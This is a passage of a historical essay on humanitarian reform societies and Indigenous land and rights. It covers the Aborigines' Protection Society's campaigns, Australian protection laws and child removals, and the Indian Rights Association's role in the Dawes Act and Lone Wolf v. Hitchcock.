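In 1860 Governor Thomas Gore Browne bought land in Taranaki without the consent of many Māori who had rights in it, and sent troops to enforce the purchase. The share of the *Aborigines' Friend* devoted to New Zealand rose from about 5% to about 45% in a year. Abington toured British towns lecturing on the war, but he had trouble finding halls, his audiences were small, and in Yeovil people were more interested in American slavery. A second war began in 1863, and the colony's government confiscated over a million acres from Māori it accused of rebellion. At the society's meeting in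 1866 William Torrens, a member of Parliament, said that anyone who failed to speak out shared the nation's guilt. There is no sign that the campaign prevented the purchase, either of the wars, or the confiscations.

These wars fit poorly with the select committee's theory. Browne was the Crown's governor, and he had kept control of Māori affairs when the settlers gained self-government in 1856. He was the kind of official the committee had trusted, yet he started a war over a land purchase. Control from London gave reformers an official to appeal to, but it did not ensure that he would listen.

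### Settlers take over

By the second Taranaki war even this was disappearing. New Zealand's ministers, who needed the support of an assembly elected mainly by settlers, were taking over Māori affairs from the governor. Most settler colonies went through a similar change in these years.

The society's method depended on British voters influencing members of Parliament, who could press the colonial secretary to instruct the governor. Under self-government, the governor had to follow the advice of local ministers and could no longer carry out a humane order from London if they objected. In theory London could still disallow a colonial law. It could also refuse to pay for the soldiers the settlers relied on, which was a serious threat during a war. But the British government wanted to save money and was happy to bring the troops home, which left it with even less to bargain with. The last British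 regiment left New Zealand in 1870.

The number of settlers was growing quickly as gold rushes and sheep farming drew emigrants from Europe. Laidlaw describes how the British government balked at the cost of the wars that colonists provoked, and disclaimed responsibility for the Indigenous peoples who had to fight those wars. Glenelg had returned land to the Xhosa with a single dispatch, but by 1866 none of his successors could have done the same in New Zealand. Hodgkin, bitter and tired, gave more of his time to the Middle East.

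The best openings for the society now lay in places that Britain still ruled directly, or did not yet rule at all.

### Fiji

In 1870 the society began campaigning for a British protectorate over Fiji. Planters had been arriving there to grow cotton, and ships' crews were kidnapping other Pacific islanders to work for them. The society admitted that most opinion in and out of Parliament was against a protectorate, so it gave the British public economic reasons to support one. Reid describes how it put Fiji's trade with the Australian colonies at £385,603 and pointed to the hundreds of seamen the trade employed.

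William Gladstone, who had sat on Buxton's committee as a young man and was now prime minister, did not want Fiji, but his government sent commissioners to investigate. In October 1874, under Benjamin Disraeli, Britain accepted an offer from Cakobau and other leading chiefs to cede the islands, and annexed them as a colony. This was more than the society had first asked for.

The society probably helped keep the question of annexing Fiji alive in London. But Cakobau had first offered the islands to Britain in 1858. By 1874 he was the nominal head of a bankrupt government run largely by white settlers, and the change of ministry in Britain then led to annexation.

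Measles reached Fiji in 1875, soon after British rule began, and killed about a quarter of the Fijians. But they kept their land better than almost any other people in this history. The colony's first resident governor, Arthur Gordon, stopped sales of Fijian land and governed through the chiefs, and Fijians kept more than four-fifths of the country. Planters could not easily get Fijian labor, so from 1879 to 1916 they brought in more than 60,000 workers from India on long contracts. Gordon's policy worked because settlers had no elected government that could overrule him. This arrangement was roughly what the select committee had recommended, but it depended on who was chosen as governor. Gordon also briefly governed New Zealand, where he could do very little for the Māori against the wishes of his ministers.

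### Three chiefs against Cecil Rhodes

In Bechuanaland, now Botswana, African rulers planned the campaign themselves. Britain had declared a protectorate over the Tswana chiefdoms in 1885, after John Mackenzie of the London Missionary Society argued for years that the imperial government should keep the Boers and the Cape's colonists out. In 1895 the government was preparing to hand the territory to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, a private company that already governed much of what is now Zimbabwe and was giving African land there to white settlers.

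Three rulers, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, sailed to Britain to object. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, advised them to come to terms with Rhodes and went on holiday. They spent the next weeks speaking in chapels and town halls around the country, on a tour organized by the London Missionary Society. One of its missionaries, W. C. Willoughby, traveled with them. Khama was a Christian who had banned alcohol in his country, and temperance campaigners quickly saw that the company's traders might sell it there. Chamberlain's party needed the votes of chapelgoers and temperance supporters.

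In November Chamberlain agreed to leave the three chiefdoms under the Crown. In return the chiefs gave up a strip of land for Rhodes's railway and accepted a tax. A few weeks later Rhodes's associate Leander Starr Jameson led the company's men on a raid into the Transvaal, the neighboring Boer republic. The raid failed, and the scandal ended any prospect of the company soon getting the rest of the territory.

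This was the clearest success in any of the three places, but the Aborigines' Protection Society had only a small part in it. The Society criticized Rhodes's company but lacked the missionaries' network of chapels. The chiefs knew what they wanted to ask for, and they had chosen an issue on which London had not yet given up its power to decide.

### Did the society extend the empire?

James Heartfield, who wrote a history of the society, argues that it came to promote British expansion. According to Reid, Heartfield argues that by the late nineteenth century the society wanted Britain to protect Indigenous peoples by ruling more of their land. He regards the protectorate as the idea the society was most attached to and did most to put into practice.

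Besides the campaign for Fiji, in 1874 the society opposed giving up the protectorate over the Gold Coast, now Ghana, after two costly wars with the neighboring Asante. It argued that Britain would lose trade by leaving, and that the people of the territory could pay for their own "improvement". The select committee of 1837, by contrast, had wanted to make it harder for colonial officials to acquire land.

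But the call for expansion sometimes came from African rulers themselves. Moshoeshoe, Hodgkin's old correspondent, asked repeatedly for British protection while the Boers of the Orange Free State were seizing his best farmland. Britain annexed his country in 1868, and it survives as Lesotho. For him, as for the Tswana chiefs, the likely alternative to British rule was conquest by people who wanted the land far more than London did. Indigenous correspondents also wrote to the society about their own claims, including land titles and the vote. They often had to present themselves as "civilized" to get a hearing.

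On the Gold Coast, Africans used the humanitarians' language against British rule. In 1897 the colonial government proposed a law that would have given it control over much of the colony's land. Local chiefs and lawyers formed their own society, the Gold Coast Aborigines' Rights Protection Society, and sent a deputation to London. Chamberlain withdrew the proposal in 1898. The London society sided with them. Under Henry Fox Bourne, its secretary from 1889, it held that nobody should be able to take native land from its owners, and it tried not to meddle with native institutions, as the University of Victoria's *Aborigines Protection Society* explains. Hodgkin's generation had wanted to replace those institutions.

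Fox Bourne's society backed its correspondents' entry into the civil service and municipal government, but stated that self-government for them was not among its aims. African leaders could therefore use the society to resist a land law or a chartered company, but not to ask Britain to leave.

Heartfield is right about the direction the society pushed. But Britain took territory in these decades for many reasons, and nobody has shown that the society's pressure decided any particular case. How the new subjects fared depended mostly on whether settlers later gained control. In 1909, the year the society merged with the Anti-Slavery Society, Parliament approved a constitution that united the Cape, Natal and the two former Boer republics under a government chosen almost entirely by white voters. The rulers of Bechuanaland and Basutoland (Lesotho) asked to stay out, and Britain kept their countries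 under its own administration.

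## Protection as government policy in Australia, 1838–1951

The Select Committee of 1835–37 proposed official protectors for Australia. By the end of 1837 the Colonial Office had agreed to try them in Port Phillip, the southern district of New South Wales that later became Victoria. Sheep farmers had started moving there only a few years earlier. Australians called them squatters because the first of them had occupied Crown land without permission.

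### The Port Phillip Protectorate

This protectorate was a colonial department with a staff of five. According to eMelbourne's *Port Phillip Protectorate*, the chief protector, George Augustus Robinson, earned £500 a year, and his four assistants earned £250 each. Robinson had earlier persuaded most of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to move to an island in Bass Strait, where many died. The assistants came from England and had no experience of Australia. Three were Wesleyan lay preachers, and the fourth, Charles Sievwright, was a former soldier.

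According to Public Record Office Victoria's *Chief Protector of Aborigines*, the governor, George Gipps, instructed each assistant protector to travel with the people of his district, learn their language, teach their children, encourage them to farm and prevent encroachment on their property. Preventing encroachment was hopeless because the government was selling squatters licenses to graze sheep on the same land. The assistants had brought large families, so they soon stopped traveling and set up stations, each with a school and a ration store.

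The protectors' main legal power was to act as magistrates in cases involving Aboriginal people, and they had no training for it. *Superintendent La Trobe and the amenability of Aboriginal people to British law* (Thiele, 2009) describes how their first investigations failed. Edward Parker reported that mounted police had shot as many as forty people on the Campaspe River, nearly a whole clan. When the attorney general asked for his source, Parker admitted that he had the story secondhand and the original informant was unreliable. By then seven or eight months had passed. Two brothers confessed to Sievwright that they had murdered several Aboriginal people, but he took their statement under oath, which made it inadmissible. In 1840 Sievwright complained that the authorities had put nobody on trial for the killings in his district. Charles La Trobe, superintendent of the Port Phillip District,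 thought this was largely Sievwright's own fault.

Better paperwork would have helped only up to a point, because the requirement to swear a Christian oath still kept most Aboriginal witnesses from testifying. In 1839 New South Wales passed a law to admit their statements when other evidence supported them. The Colonial Office disallowed it the next year on legal advice, blocking a reform that its own protectors needed and the colony had accepted. The British Parliament came to support the reform in 1843, but by then the colony no longer supported it.

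The British government had created the department but expected New South Wales to pay for it. The squatters and the local press were hostile. Gipps also distrusted the protectors, and warned La Trobe to handle them carefully because influential people in England would believe their reports. In 1842 La Trobe reported that the system was bound to fail, and Gipps and the colonial secretary in London agreed. Spending fell from roughly £5,000 a year in 1839–43 (about £24,000 in total) to a little over £2,000 a year in 1843–50 (£17,000 in total). A committee of the New South Wales legislature recommended abolition in 1849, and the government closed the department.

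The stations gave some people food, medicine and refuge that they would probably have lacked otherwise, but had no other obvious effect on the course of settlement. The protectors were poor magistrates, as La Trobe said, but even the best magistrate could not have kept sheep off Aboriginal land without the government's support.

### Power over Aboriginal people

The protectors at Port Phillip were meant to restrain settlers, but the protection laws that the colonies and states passed from 1869 onward gave officials power mainly over Aboriginal people. The local protector was usually a police officer. By then many officials expected people of full Aboriginal descent to die out, and thought the government's task was to feed them and keep them out of settlers' way.

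These laws regulated most of a person's life:

- **Residence.** From 1897 a Queensland minister could order Aboriginal families onto reserves, or from one reserve to another. Under South Australia's law of 1911, anyone who refused such an order committed an offense.
- **Marriage.** From 1901 an Aboriginal woman in Queensland needed a protector's permission to marry a man who was not Aboriginal.
- **Work and wages.** Officials controlled who could employ Aboriginal people. In Queensland protectors could also collect workers' wages and hold the money for them, and many workers never received all of it. In 2019 the state agreed to pay A$190 million to settle a claim by workers and their families.

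Governments could also change who counted as Aboriginal. The Australian Human Rights Commission cites a count of more than 67 definitions in over 700 pieces of legislation. Victoria and New South Wales used narrower definitions to force people of mixed descent off the reserves, which separated them from their relatives and cut off their rations. In 1939, South Australia gave its new protection board the power to declare that a person of good character "shall cease to be an aborigine".

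Governments spent very little on the care that was supposed to justify this control. In 1938–39 the federal government, which ran the Northern Territory, spent about £1 a year on each Aboriginal person there, while a non-Indigenous pensioner received £42 10s.

### How a guardian could take a child

In South Australia, the power to remove Aboriginal children grew out of a guardianship law that sounded harmless. The 1844 law made the Protector the legal guardian of Aboriginal children whose parents were dead or unknown, or where one parent agreed. A 1911 law made the Chief Protector the guardian of every Aboriginal child up to the age of 21, even if the parents were alive. In 1923, another law allowed the Chief Protector to commit many of these children to state institutions, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's summary of the state's legislation.

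The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Grounds for Reparation*, a chapter of the 1997 national inquiry's report, explains why guardianship mattered so much:

1. Under the common law, parents were their children's guardians. A guardian could decide where a child lived and could even confine the child, within reason.
2. Only a court could take this power from parents, and it had to look at the individual case first.
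3. The protection laws gave the power to an official, for all Aboriginal children at once.
4. The official could then place a child in an institution without committing the wrong of false imprisonment, because a guardian was allowed to do so.
5. Nobody had to prove that the parents had neglected the child. It was enough that the child was Aboriginal, or in some places of mixed descent.

Western Australia gave an official this kind of guardianship from 1905, the Northern Territory from 1910 and Queensland from 1939. New South Wales reached much the same result without it. From 1915 its Aborigines Protection Board could remove any Aboriginal child after its own inquiry. Parents could appeal to a court, but few knew this or could find anyone to help them.

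Some officials objected to removing children. In February 1910 Thomas Clode, a police inspector and sub-protector at Port Augusta in South Australia, advised his superiors to leave the children of mixed descent alone. He wrote that their mothers looked after them well and would fight to keep them, and that settlers inland regarded the plan as little better than kidnapping. The state's Protector, W. G. South, replied that the children would otherwise grow up as "savages", and regretted that their parents could not see this. He nonetheless recommended that, for the time being, only children without proper care be taken. The next year's law removed the need to prove in court that a child lacked proper care.

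By this time officials wanted children of mixed descent to disappear into the white population. In Queensland and Western Australia, officials took many children from their mothers at about four, housed them in dormitories and sent them out to work at about fourteen. Girls usually became domestic servants. If a girl became pregnant, she went back to the settlement to have her baby, and officials later took that child too. In 1937 a national conference of officials endorsed the "ultimate absorption" of people of mixed descent. Reformers in the United States had built boarding schools to change children in a similar way, though Australian officials relied more on ancestry and skin color.

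From 1940 New South Wales removed Aboriginal children under its ordinary child welfare law, which required a court to find neglect. Other governments later did the same. Courts often treated poverty as neglect, and many Aboriginal families could not claim the benefits that kept poor white families together. Removals increased in the 1950s and 1960s.

### What the 1997 inquiry found

The federal government set up a national inquiry in 1995. In 1997 it concluded that officials had forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from 1910 to 1970, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The range is wide because the surviving records are poor. Even at the lower figure, removal was a common risk for Indigenous children, and the inquiry found that no Indigenous family had escaped the effects.

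The inquiry tried to judge governments by the law of their own time. It found that they had deprived children of liberty and parents of their rights without the safeguards that protected white families, and that they had failed as guardians. Children in the institutions went hungry, and many suffered beatings or sexual abuse. Staff told some of them, falsely, that their parents were dead. In 1874 an official commission in New South Wales had condemned large institutions for children and recommended foster families, but governments kept putting Aboriginal children in institutions for about ninety more years.

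The inquiry also found that the removals broke international law after the Second World War, as systematic racial discrimination and as genocide. The finding of genocide is still disputed. The Genocide Convention of 1948 covers the forcible transfer of children, but only if it is intended to destroy a group as such. The inquiry thought that a policy of absorbing Aboriginal people met this test, even when officials believed they were helping the children. Later in 1997 the High Court decided, in a case about the Northern Territory, that because the law there required officials to act in Aboriginal people's interests, it had not authorized genocide. The decision did not settle what officials intended. The finding of discrimination is much harder to dispute, since the laws applied different rules to Aboriginal families.

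### The Association for the Protection of Native Races

Most of these laws were already in place when the Association for the Protection of Native Races began work in 1911. It wanted the federal government to take charge of Aboriginal affairs everywhere, enlarge the reserves and see that workers received cash wages. It did not seek to remove the officials' powers, and in January 1912 its council praised the "humane feelings" of Queensland's Chief Protector.

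The association's first test came from Western Australia, where in September 1911 police had killed fourteen Aboriginal people whom they suspected of murdering two settlers. The association declared that the story, if true, would outrage any civilized community, but Reid shows that it put most of its effort into giving the state government a chance to clear its name. The premier, John Scadden, asked the association to mark the most urgent recommendations in the report of an earlier royal commission, which had led to the 1905 law that made the Chief Protector the guardian of the state's Aboriginal children. He then published a list of what his government was already doing about those recommendations, which delighted the association.

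Scadden thus gained a public endorsement from the people best placed to criticize him. As reformers often do, the association may have hoped politeness would win it influence, but it obtained nothing for the families of the dead.

The association became inactive in 1923 and was less deferential when it revived in 1927. In 1928 the federal government asked for a report on conditions in the territory, partly under pressure from the association, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Protest and Reform in the 1920s and 1930s*. The government chose J. W. Bleakley, Queensland's Chief Protector, to write the report.

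In August 1928, Aboriginal men killed a white dingo trapper at Coniston, a cattle station in Central Australia, and police and settlers began killing Aboriginal people in reprisal. The Central Land Council's *Coniston Brochure 2018* (2018) records that at least 17 people were dead by August 30 and a second round of killing lasted until mid-October. So That We Remember's *August Thirteen* notes that the government appointed a board of inquiry after missionary and humanitarian societies lobbied for one. The board counted 31 dead, found every killing justified, and partly blamed missionaries who preached that all men were equal. Reid thinks about 70 deaths is more likely, though estimates run as high as 200.

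The association said that this was what one could expect from an official board and that the government needed educating. Aubrey Abbott, the responsible minister, answered that he had a duty to the white settlers and that such groups were forgetting the needs of their own people.

In the 1910s more than five members of Australian parliaments had sat on the association's committee, but by 1930 none did. Reid connects their departure with the association's new hostility to the government. This is plausible, but some may have left during the four inactive years. In any case, the association had lost its allies in parliament by the time it began criticising the government.

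### Arnhem Land, 1933

On August 1, 1933, Dhakiyarr Wirrpanda, a leader of the Yolngu people of northeastern Arnhem Land, speared a policeman, Albert McColl, on an island off the coast. McColl was part of a patrol investigating the killing of Japanese fishermen and had chained four Yolngu women, one of them Dhakiyarr's wife.

Officials in Darwin planned a punitive expedition against the Yolngu. Gibson, in *Communists and the 1933 campaign that ended frontier massacres in Australia*, reproduces the telegram that the territory's administrator sent to Canberra on August 27. In it, the administrator requested twenty rifles, 2,000 rounds of ammunition, revolvers and shotguns for a party of 24 men and a cook, and described Aboriginal casualties as inevitable. On September 2 the interior minister, John Perkins, told reporters that he had approved the equipment.

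Churches and reformers then sent in many protests. On September 4 Cabinet postponed its decision, although ministers still wanted strong action, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Murders by Natives* (1933). The next day the prime minister, Joseph Lyons, denied that anyone had contemplated a punitive expedition. But the police kept preparing for combat, and on September 8 Perkins said the administrator would have a free hand.

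More protests followed, now largely from trade unions and groups of unemployed workers, many of them encouraged by the Communist Party. About 500 people attended a meeting in Melbourne on September 13 and voted against sending any armed party. The same day, the association sent Perkins a telegram in which it also opposed an armed expedition, but added that if police did go, they should carry shotguns instead of rifles. On September 30 Perkins agreed that unarmed missionaries should go to the Yolngu and ask the men responsible to surrender.

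There is strong evidence that protest stopped the expedition. The plan and the list of weapons survive, and ministers had supported both until the letters arrived. The Otago Daily Times's *Groote Eylandt* (1933), written in Sydney on September 14 by a correspondent with little sympathy for the protesters, reported that public protest had compelled the government to give up the expedition. The government did send a small party of police to guard a nearby mission. The police still wanted to go on the expedition and complained bitterly afterward. Officials also knew that the Coniston killings had caused an outcry, so the earlier protests may have helped, even though they had failed at the time. The main gap in the evidence is that Gibson cites no private document in which a minister gives the reason, and has to infer it from the timing.

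It is harder to say which protesters changed the government's plans. Henry Reynolds credits the churches and humanitarian groups with forcing the government to retreat in the first week of September. Gibson replies that plans for an armed police party continued for three more weeks and that the labor movement defeated them. The labor movement sent about half of the 56 protests from organizations in the government's file. Gibson is right that the first retreat was incomplete. But missionaries had offered early in September to go in alone, and without that offer ministers would have had no easy way to make peaceful arrests. The association's part was modest, since its first letter in the file dates from September 4, nearly three weeks after a smaller group in Perth had written.

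The campaign probably saved many Yolngu lives, and Gibson argues that it effectively ended official massacres on the frontier. Dhakiyarr went to Darwin with the missionaries in 1934, and a court there sentenced him to death. After more protests, the High Court overturned his conviction in November. He disappeared after his release, and the police most likely killed him.

### What Aboriginal organizations asked for

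According to the historian Alison Holland, whose work Reid summarizes, Aboriginal activists in these years tended to ask for self-determination, while white reformers generally asked for enlightened administration, meaning better policies from a government that settlers would still control.

In 1927 the Australian Aboriginal Progressive Association, which Aboriginal people in New South Wales had founded a few years earlier, petitioned the state's premier for enough land for every Aboriginal family and an end to the removal of children. It also wanted to replace the Protection Board with a board of Aboriginal people under a chairman appointed by the government. In 1935 the Association for the Protection of Native Races complained that seven inexperienced ministers had been responsible for Aboriginal affairs in ten years, and proposed a permanent commission protected from party politics. The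 commission might well have produced more competent officials, but they would have been harder to remove, and the people under their control would have had no more say than before.

Holland's distinction describes a tendency, but some Aboriginal groups put equal citizenship first. The Aborigines Progressive Association, which William Ferguson and Jack Patten launched in 1937, sought full citizen rights and the repeal of the special laws. AIATSIS's *'We hereby make protest'* records that it also promised to examine every proposal from Aboriginal people's point of view. Ferguson called publicly for an inquiry into the New South Wales Protection Board, and a parliamentary committee began one in November 1937.

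In 1940, an Aborigines Welfare Board replaced the board and continued to remove children. In 1951, the last year of the Association for the Protection of Native Races, a national conference agreed that the aim of policy was assimilation.

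## The Indian Rights Association and the division of tribal land

Australian reformers mostly accepted that officials should control Aboriginal people's lives, and asked for better officials. In the United States, an Indian agent ran each reservation for the federal government, handed out the rations that many families lived on, and could cut those rations to punish a chief. American reformers of the 1880s wanted to abolish the agents, because they thought Indians who owned farms and had the rights of citizens would need no guardian. The law they promoted for this purpose helped strip the tribes of about two-thirds of their remaining land.

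### Philadelphia, 1882

In 1882 Herbert Welsh, a young Philadelphia artist, and Henry Pancoast visited the Sioux in Dakota Territory. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Indian Rights Associations*, they came home worried about the Sioux's living conditions and about corruption in the Indian Bureau. On December 15 they described what they had seen to about thirty wealthy men at the house of Welsh's father, and the group founded the Indian Rights Association. The Women's National Indian Association, also in Philadelphia, had been active since 1879.

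Welsh ran the new group for decades, without pay for at least the first 25 years. In a pamphlet about those years, the Indian Rights Association (1907) recalled the advice that Edwin Stanton, Lincoln's secretary of war, gave a bishop who had come to him about some Indians. Stanton told him to go to the people, because Congress never redressed a wrong until they demanded it. By the time of the pamphlet, the association had distributed about 600,000 copies of its publications. Its first lobbyist in Washington, Charles Painter, and a successor, S. M. Brosius, watched for bills on Indian affairs and told members of Congress what was wrong with them. If a bad bill passed anyway, the association asked the president to veto it. Its investigators visited the reservations to gather facts for this work. Each fall its leaders met allied groups and sympathetic officials at Lake Mohonk to agree on what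 to ask for next.

The association's first campaign succeeded. In 1882 Congress had sent a commission under Newton Edmunds, a former governor of Dakota Territory, to find out whether the Sioux would give up about half of the Great Sioux Reservation. An 1868 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to agree to any such cession. Reid describes how Edmunds exceeded his instructions and pressured and deceived the Sioux into signing the land away. Many Sioux protested, the association took up their complaint, and a congressional committee confirmed that Edmunds had obtained signatures improperly. Congress dropped the agreement, and the Sioux kept about 11 million acres for six more years.

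But the association had objected to the fraud and the terms, and did not mind settlers getting the land. It soon backed a replacement bill by Senator Henry Dawes that would open much the same land to settlers.

### Why private property was supposed to help

A tribe usually had only the right to occupy its reservation, while the government held the title. In February 1885 the government opened 500,000 acres of the Crow Creek reservation, in what is now South Dakota, to settlers by executive order, without paying the people who lived there. The association took the facts to the new president, Grover Cleveland, who revoked the order. After that, it was reasonable to think that Indians needed the kind of title white farmers had, which no president could cancel by executive order.

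Reformers also expected private property to free Indians from their agents. Politicians gave agents their jobs as rewards, and many agents were incompetent or stole. Painter told the Lake Mohonk conference in 1887 that an agent's rules could have no hold on a citizen who could appeal to the Constitution.

Reformers also believed that a man who worked his own land would learn thrift and self-reliance, and that common ownership prevented this. Harmon (2003) notes in *American Indians and Land Monopolies* that early American leaders had already hoped individual ownership would both "civilize" Indians and reduce the territory they claimed.

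Their best argument was that the reservations were doomed. Dawes told the same conference that a new railroad across one reservation was already "black with emigrants". If settlers were going to take the land anyway, they reasoned, a secure 160 acres for each family was better than the tribe losing everything. This assumed that settlers who had ignored treaties would respect deeds. Alice Fletcher, an ethnologist who was dividing a reservation in Nebraska under the new law, wrote to the conference that white neighbors resented anything like equality with Indians, and that no law would change this. Counties also disliked having to provide services to people whose land they could not tax.

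The government had divided tribal land before. In 1879 a House committee looked into 14 earlier cases and judged only two successful.

### Objections before the Act

In May 1880 the House Committee on Indian Affairs recommended a general allotment bill. Its majority argued that Indians needed allotment in order to survive and that Congress could change treaties by passing a law, according to the catalog entry for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lands in severalty to Indians*. The minority of the committee disagreed with nearly all of this. As Teaching American History summarizes their report, they made these objections:

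- The bill would apply an untested theory, that owning land civilizes the owner, to every Indian in the country at once.
- Most Indians had no experience of this kind of farming. Even white men would fail at it if all they received was land.
- The bill contradicted itself. It gave the Indian land because he was a man like any other, but kept him under guardianship because he was not.
- Its real purpose was to get land that treaties had promised to the tribes.

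The minority wrote that doing this "in the name of Greed" would be bad enough, but that doing it in the name of humanity was "infinitely worse". Stanford University's *Research links 19th-century land program to sharp rise in Native American mortality* (2025) quotes this passage as a comment on the law of 1887, but it was written seven years earlier, so the reformers had plenty of time to consider it.

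The most persistent critic in the following years was Thomas Bland, a physician from a Quaker family. *Dr. Thomas A. Bland, Critic of Forced Assimilation* (Cowger 1992) describes how Bland took over *The Council Fire*, a monthly journal on Indian affairs, in 1882 and founded the National Indian Defense Association in 1885. Like his opponents, Bland expected Indians eventually to adopt white Americans' laws, religion and way of owning land, but he thought they should do so gradually and by choice.

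Bland proposed that the government give each tribe full title to its reservation, to hold in common. Schools would come next, and each tribe would decide when its members were ready to divide the land. His colleague A. J. Willard argued that inexperience was no reason to deny a tribe its title, since white infants could own property with a guardian to look after it. Willard also asked why, if individual Indians were ready to own land, their tribes were not.

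This plan followed the example of the Cherokees, Choctaws, Chickasaws, Creeks and Seminoles, who had received such titles when the government moved them west in the 1830s. Bland said they had "solved the problem of civilization for themselves". Indians in their territory gave his association much of its support and money.

A tribal title would not have protected the land forever. These five tribes won an exemption from the Act of 1887, but in 1893 Congress created a commission under Dawes to get their agreement to allotment, and in 1898 it authorized allotment without waiting for that agreement. Still, they avoided allotment eleven years longer than tribes that lacked such titles and had fewer allies in Washington.

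### The clause on consent

How many Indians wanted allotment is uncertain, though the simplest way to find out was to ask each tribe. In one annual report, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs called the demand for individual title "almost universal" among reservation Indians. Another report from that office described serious objections from the more prosperous Indians and compared the policy to dividing New York City's real estate equally among its inhabitants. Some Indians certainly wanted deeds, because a deed might save them from removal.

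The House wanted to require tribal consent to allotment. In 1884 it amended an earlier allotment bill to require the approval of two-thirds of a tribe's adult men. Reformers such as Lyman Abbott, a minister prominent at Lake Mohonk, opposed that version because they wanted allotment to be compulsory. In December 1886 the House passed Dawes's bill with another amendment requiring tribal consent, and Bland agreed to support it. The Senate refused the amendment. Dawes persuaded the conference committee to drop it, and Cleveland signed the law on February 8, 1887.

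Congress would probably have passed some allotment law without the Indian Rights Association, because such bills had support before it existed and western members wanted the land. The reformers' influence is easier to see in the loss of the clause requiring tribal consent, which the House had voted for and their closest ally in the Senate removed. The clause might not have saved much land, because officials could pressure people into signing, as Edmunds had. But it would have given each tribe a chance to refuse and given lawyers something to argue in court.

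Bland lost partly because his opponents were better connected. Dawes chaired the Senate's Indian committee and could count on about a dozen eastern Republicans. *The Council Fire* had fewer than a thousand subscribers before Bland became editor, while Welsh could send out nearly 3,000 copies of a single letter attacking him. Bland's critics also said the chiefs were paying him. Bland made enemies easily. He accused Valentine McGillycuddy, the agent at the Pine Ridge reservation, of robbing the Sioux and persecuting their leader Red Cloud, but the association regarded McGillycuddy as a model agent. When Bland visited in June 1884 at Red Cloud's invitation, McGillycuddy put him off the reservation within two hours. Cleveland's administration eventually dismissed McGillycuddy, but by then Bland and Welsh could no longer work together.

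I think what the two plans offered mattered more. The association's plan gave reformers a path to assimilation and gave settlers millions of acres. Bland's plan would have kept the land with the tribes, who had few votes. The association had much less success when it opposed what settlers wanted. The government followed its 1887 advice against removing tribes from western Oklahoma only until the next president took office.

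Hiram Price, the commissioner of Indian affairs from 1881 to 1885, argued bluntly against requiring Indians' consent. Oberg, in *The Age of Dispossession*, quotes him as saying of Indians and white Americans that "The few must yield to the many."

### The Sioux Act of 1889

The Act of 1887 did not settle what would happen to the Sioux reservation, because the Sioux still had their treaty. In 1886 Welsh had published a leaflet calling for the reservation to be opened immediately. He wrote that the association could not stop the "legitimate advance of emigration and civilization" and would not if it could.

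But Welsh did insist on the treaty's rule that three-quarters of the Sioux men had to consent. When a House bill offered the Sioux a better price but left out this rule, Welsh and Dawes forced its sponsors to restore it. Welsh refused to work with Bland's association against the bill, even though both objected to it. In April 1888 Congress authorized negotiations on these terms. William Vilas, the secretary of the interior, then asked Welsh whom the Sioux would trust as negotiators. Vilas appointed two friends of the Indian Rights Association, including Richard Henry Pratt, the founder of the Carlisle boarding school, but the Sioux refused to sign.

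Congress offered better terms in 1889. A new commission under General George Crook collected the signatures that summer, warning the Sioux that they might otherwise lose the land for nothing. The Sioux gave up about 9 million acres and kept six separate reservations. The association supported the Act, and in 1907 still described Dawes's plan for opening the reservation as "equitable" and listed it among its own achievements.

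Soon after the Sioux signed, the government cut their beef rations. On December 29, 1890, soldiers killed well over a hundred Sioux men, women and children at Wounded Knee, on the Pine Ridge reservation. The association blamed the violence on a cowardly and inefficient agent who owed his job to politics, and it used the outcry to win civil service rules for 629 jobs in the Indian service. The reform was useful, and the agent had panicked. But by concentrating on him, the association avoided asking whether hunger and the loss of land, which it had helped bring about, were also to blame.

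### How the Dawes Act worked

The Act of 1887 set out a procedure for dividing a reservation:

1. The president chose a reservation with land suitable for farming or grazing and ordered a survey.
2. Besides the 160 acres for the head of a family, the Act allowed 80 for a single adult or an orphan and 40 for any other child. Married women received no land of their own until 1891, when Congress changed the share to 80 acres for each person.
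3. People had four years to choose their plots, after which an official chose for them. Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024), in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy*, cite a 1928 survey that found officials had assigned about 80% of allottees their land. One person's plots could be miles apart.
4. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years. The owner could farm it but could not sell or mortgage it, and the county could not tax it.
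5. The owner became a US citizen on receiving the plot, and got full title to it when the trust ended.
6. When the government bought the surplus land, it kept the tribe's money at 3% interest, and Congress decided how to spend it on the tribe's "education and civilization".

Dawes called this a "self-acting machine" at Lake Mohonk in 1887. When Painter asked who would guide the Indians through the change, Dawes replied that the reformers would, and Painter said he had no time. Later in the conference Dawes warned that an Indian left on a homestead with no house and nobody to advise him would have been better off without the land, but the Act did not require anyone to provide a house or advice.

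### One reservation in Oklahoma

The Kiowas, Comanches and Apaches shared a reservation of nearly 3 million acres in southwestern Oklahoma. In 1892 a federal commission led by David Jerome obtained an agreement to divide it, under which every member of the three tribes would receive 160 acres. A treaty of 1867 required three-quarters of the men to approve any cession. Many of them said that interpreters had misled them, and the Interior Department later found that the commission had too few signatures. Congress ratified the agreement anyway in 1900, with changes that it never put to the tribes. The government then divided the land as follows:

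| Use | Acres | Share of the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Plots for about 2,760 members of the tribes | 443,338 | 15% |
| Pasture for the tribes in common | 480,000 | 16% |
| Agency, schools and missions | 11,972 | less than 1% |
| Surplus land for settlers | 2,033,583 | 68% |

The price was $2 million, or about a dollar an acre for the surplus land. Settlers received most of that land through a 1901 lottery, whose winners got the first rights to claim 160-acre lots. The government sold the Big Pasture, the largest of the common grazing lands, by sealed bid in 1906, according to *Gender gaps in frontier entrepreneurship?* (2022), a study of the lottery winners.

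The law's stated aim was to turn Indians into farmers, and 160 acres was the standard size of a homestead. But the land was dry grassland, better for cattle than for crops, and the tribes had been earning money by leasing it to ranchers.

### *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued in 1901 to stop the government from carrying out the agreement. After he lost in two courts, the Indian Rights Association joined the appeal to the Supreme Court and hired a Philadelphia lawyer, Hampton Carson, to argue it. The case turned on three points:

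- Lone Wolf's side argued that the treaty of 1867 protected the land, that the agreement was fraudulent, and that Congress could not take property without due process.
- The government answered that Congress had authority over tribal land and could override a treaty.
- The Court agreed with the government in January 1903. It also declined to look into the alleged fraud, on the ground that judges had to presume Congress was acting in good faith.

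By then settlers had been living on the land for over a year.

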